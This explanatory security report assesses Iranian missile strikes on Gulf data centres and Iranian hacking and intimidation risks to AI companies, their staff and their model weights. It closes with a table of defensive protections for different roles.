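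AWS designs its services to survive the loss of a building by dividing each region into at least three zones, up to 100 kilometres apart, and letting customers keep copies of their data in more than one. This works well against a fire or a power cut, which normally affects one place at a time, but a military campaign can hit several zones within weeks. In April a second zone in Bahrain failed, and the whole region went offline.

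On 15 September AWS announced that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain, or only in one of the three Emirati zones. Customers with another copy outside the region could still restore their data. Markovic (2026) reports in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* that most customers had already moved elsewhere, using backups where they had them.

The Revolutionary Guards have claimed some of these attacks. On 2 April they announced that they had struck Amazon in Bahrain and the software company Oracle in Dubai, according to bne IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* (2026). Two outside accounts support the claim about Amazon. According to Pattanaik's *Amazon's Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say* (2026), Bahrain's interior ministry had confirmed a fire at an unnamed company's site after an Iranian attack,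 and a source told the Financial Times that the strike had damaged Amazon's operations. Neither account supports the claim about Oracle.

### The Guards' list and the threats to AI sites

Earlier in the war, Tasnim had published a list of offices and cloud sites in Israel and the Gulf belonging to Google, Microsoft, Palantir, IBM, Nvidia and Oracle, UNB reported. On 31 March the Guards named 18 companies as targets, including those six, Apple, Meta, Intel, Cisco, the Emirati AI company G42, Boeing and the bank JP Morgan. The Guards accused American technology and AI companies of being "the primary element in designing and tracking assassination targets", according to bne IntelliNews.

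This accusation is the best evidence of a motive specific to AI companies. Whether or not it is true, it gives the Guards a reason to treat a company that supplies the American or Israeli armed forces as part of the war. The list is less useful for predicting which company they will attack next, because it did not include Amazon, whose data centres Iran had already hit and would claim to have hit again two days later.

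In early April the Guards threatened an AI site by name for the first time. They released a video promising the "complete and utter annihilation" of OpenAI's $30 billion Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi if the United States attacked Iran's civilian infrastructure, according to The Next Web's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI’s $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026).

Mohsen Rezaei, a former commander of the Guards who now heads Iran's Supreme National Security Council, has since made similar threats twice:

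- **October:** Rezaei threatened "cables, data centers, AI facilities and other sites in the region" if intense fighting resumed, according to Fortune's *Senior Iranian official threatens to attack cables, data centers, and AI facilities* (2026).
- **30 November:** Rezaei told CNN that Iran would "also target artificial intelligence data centers" this time. He predicted that attacks on American-linked sites could cause the "greatest economic crisis of the century", as Cook (2026) reports in *Iran threatens US-owned data centers*.

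Rezaei's words "this time" and "also" imply that Iran had not deliberately attacked an AI data centre before. *Local Americans Beg Iran to Blow Up the Data Centers* (Landymore, 2026) likewise describes the sites hit earlier in the year as non-AI data centres. Ordinary cloud data centres also run AI services, however, so the distinction is not sharp.

Both threats applied only if the United States attacked again, and both concerned sites in the Middle East. Even the headline of Press TV's *If attacked again, Iran will target US tech assets* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster, limits the October threat to West Asia. Rezaei did not mention hacking in his quoted remarks.

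Rezaei's economic prediction is much less believable than the threat itself. The International Energy Agency expects the United States to have about half of the world's data centre market by 2030, so most of the industry is out of range of Iran's missiles. Stephen N R points out that Gulf countries have shown they can intercept missiles and drones, and that attacking civilian sites would damage Iran's relations with its neighbours. However, threats can raise insurance costs and worry investors even if Iran never acts on them.

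If large-scale fighting resumes, Iran is likely to attack data centres in the Gulf again, since it has already done so and has repeatedly threatened to. Whether an attack succeeds will depend mainly on air defences. An AI company whose site is destroyed would lose expensive chips and computing capacity, and its staff there could be killed. The company should not lose its models if it keeps copies on another continent.

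### What hackers could do to an AI company

Hacking lets Iran attack a company's headquarters in California, which is beyond the range of Iranian missiles. It is also easier to deny than a drone strike, and it continued after the April ceasefire. But victims can usually repair the damage. Stryker lost about three weeks of production in March, whereas AWS was still replacing equipment in the Emirates six months after the strikes.

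In the most plausible serious attack, an intruder would use a stolen administrator account to wipe laptops or delete cloud servers, much like the attacks on Stryker and on Storm-1084's victim in 2023. For an AI company, the worst losses would probably be source code, research results and saved checkpoints of a model still in training. If the attackers also deleted the backups, the company could lose months of work.

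Iranian hackers could also publish stolen messages and staff records. An AI company's internal arguments about safety or military contracts would interest journalists, and Handala could embarrass the company without access to its models. A hack-and-leak operation would therefore be easier than sabotage and is probably more likely.

Data centre cooling systems are another possible target. In May 2026 a persona called Cyber Isnaad Front attacked an industrial refrigeration system in Israel and programmed it to fail. Recorded Future thinks the attackers must have understood the inner workings of Windows and the physics of refrigerants. Data centres use different cooling equipment, so the attack does not show that Iran could stop their cooling, but some of the knowledge would carry over.

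Iranian hackers are likely to attack American technology companies whether or not the bombing resumes. In a given year, Iran is unlikely to cause a long shutdown at any one AI developer, but it is even less likely to steal that developer's best model. A shutdown is easier because the attackers would need only one powerful account and would not have to stay hidden once the damage began.

### The known attempts on AI staff and researchers

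The best-known attempt by state-linked hackers to phish a leading AI developer's staff was apparently Chinese. In 2024 a suspected China-based group called SweetSpecter posed as a ChatGPT user and asked OpenAI employees for customer support. The malware attached to the messages could have taken screenshots and copied data. OpenAI's filters blocked the messages before they reached work inboxes, as Fiegerman (2024) reports in *OpenAI says China-linked group tried to phish its employees*.

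None of the best-known Iranian operations was a confirmed attack on a developer of leading AI models or its staff. This is only weak evidence that such attacks have not happened, since the public knows about SweetSpecter only because OpenAI chose to disclose it. The closest Iranian parallel is APT42's approach to Israeli computer scientists in June 2025, during Iran's war with Israel.

Iranian hackers have also collected the kind of information they would need to target AI companies' staff. According to Recorded Future, OpenAI reported in October 2024 that the Iranian group Storm-0817 had used ChatGPT to translate LinkedIn profiles into Persian. An engineer's profile often lists their employer, speciality and university, which is enough to write a convincing job offer or identify someone who studied in Tehran.

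### Policy staff, executives and families

People who work on AI policy are probably the easiest targets to reach. Their employers publish their names and interests, and they routinely accept invitations from strangers. APT42 already uses fake conference invitations and interview requests to target experts on Iran, and it would only need to change the topic to AI. Iran might want to know how the United States plans to restrict chips, or which AI systems the US military intends to buy. It could learn more about these plans from a policy adviser's email than from a model's weights.

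Iranian hackers will very likely try to phish someone who works on AI policy or research over the next year. They will probably be most interested in people who also work on defence, sanctions or the Middle East. A specialist in copyright law, for example, is a much less likely target unless hackers want to use that person's account to reach a colleague.

Iran may also target executives to frighten them or punish their companies. Hackers targeted Las Vegas Sands because of Sheldon Adelson's remarks about bombing Iran, but an AI executive may become a target without saying anything about the country. TechSpot reported that the Guards' video about Stargate showed photographs of Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft, whose companies are partners in the project. Putting their photographs in a propaganda video was intimidation, but it is not evidence that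 Iran was planning to harm any of them.

Well-known executives are also easy to imitate. In 2026 someone impersonated a senior executive of the broadcaster Iran International in voice messages to an Iranian activist, apparently using an AI-generated voice. The same method could work on an AI company's employees, because hours of recordings of their chief executive speaking are usually online.

Employees with family in Iran could face the most serious pressure, because Iranian officials could treat an engineer's parents as they have treated the relatives of BBC Persian journalists. Officials might first ask the employee for something small, such as a colleague's phone number or the name of whoever manages a certain server. An employee who agreed might then be afraid to refuse the next request.

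Most of the documented pressure of this kind has targeted journalists and activists, so its use against AI staff is an inference. The inference is plausible because the method takes few resources and Iran's security services already have experience with it, but because such pressure is secret, its likelihood can't be usefully estimated.

Ordinary contact with Iran is a poor warning sign. A study of Iranian AI research from 1978 to 2022 found that Iranian researchers' foreign co-authors were most often in the United States, according to Recorded Future. Many American researchers therefore have innocent professional ties to Iran. Hackers can imitate these ties, for example by posing as a former co-author with a new draft.

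### The softest targets and the protections that matter most

The table applies the methods of earlier Iranian attacks to the people and systems of a typical AI organisation.

| Person or system | What makes it vulnerable | Most useful protection |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and communications staff | They answer strangers and often use private accounts | Hardware keys or passkeys on work and private accounts |
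| Engineers looking for a new job | They expect to run coding tests | A separate computer for unknown files |
| Customer support and IT helpdesk | They have to open attachments and reset logins | Isolated viewing of attachments; a call back before any reset |
| Device and cloud administrators | One account can erase thousands of machines | Approval by a second person; backups that administrators cannot delete |
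| IT and building contractors | They connect from outside, often with shared passwords | Access only to named machines at agreed times |
| Employees with relatives in Iran | Officials can threaten the family | Confidential help, with no penalty for reporting a threat |
| Servers that hold model weights | Few accounts can reach them, but a theft cannot be undone | Limits on outgoing data; two people to approve any copy |

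A small think tank or university group should start with the first row. Many such organisations have no security staff, and their most valuable possession is usually their correspondence. Hardware keys are cheap and work against APT42's fake login pages if staff also remove weaker login methods.

An AI developer should give the fourth row the most urgent attention, because Iran has already shown that it can do this kind of damage. The company should also test whether it can rebuild its systems from backups when its normal logins are unavailable.

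Iran is not the most likely thief of model weights, but limits on copying them work against more capable states and insiders of any nationality. The limits would also make it harder for an employee under pressure to hand over a model, and the employee could truthfully tell an Iranian official that no one person can copy it.
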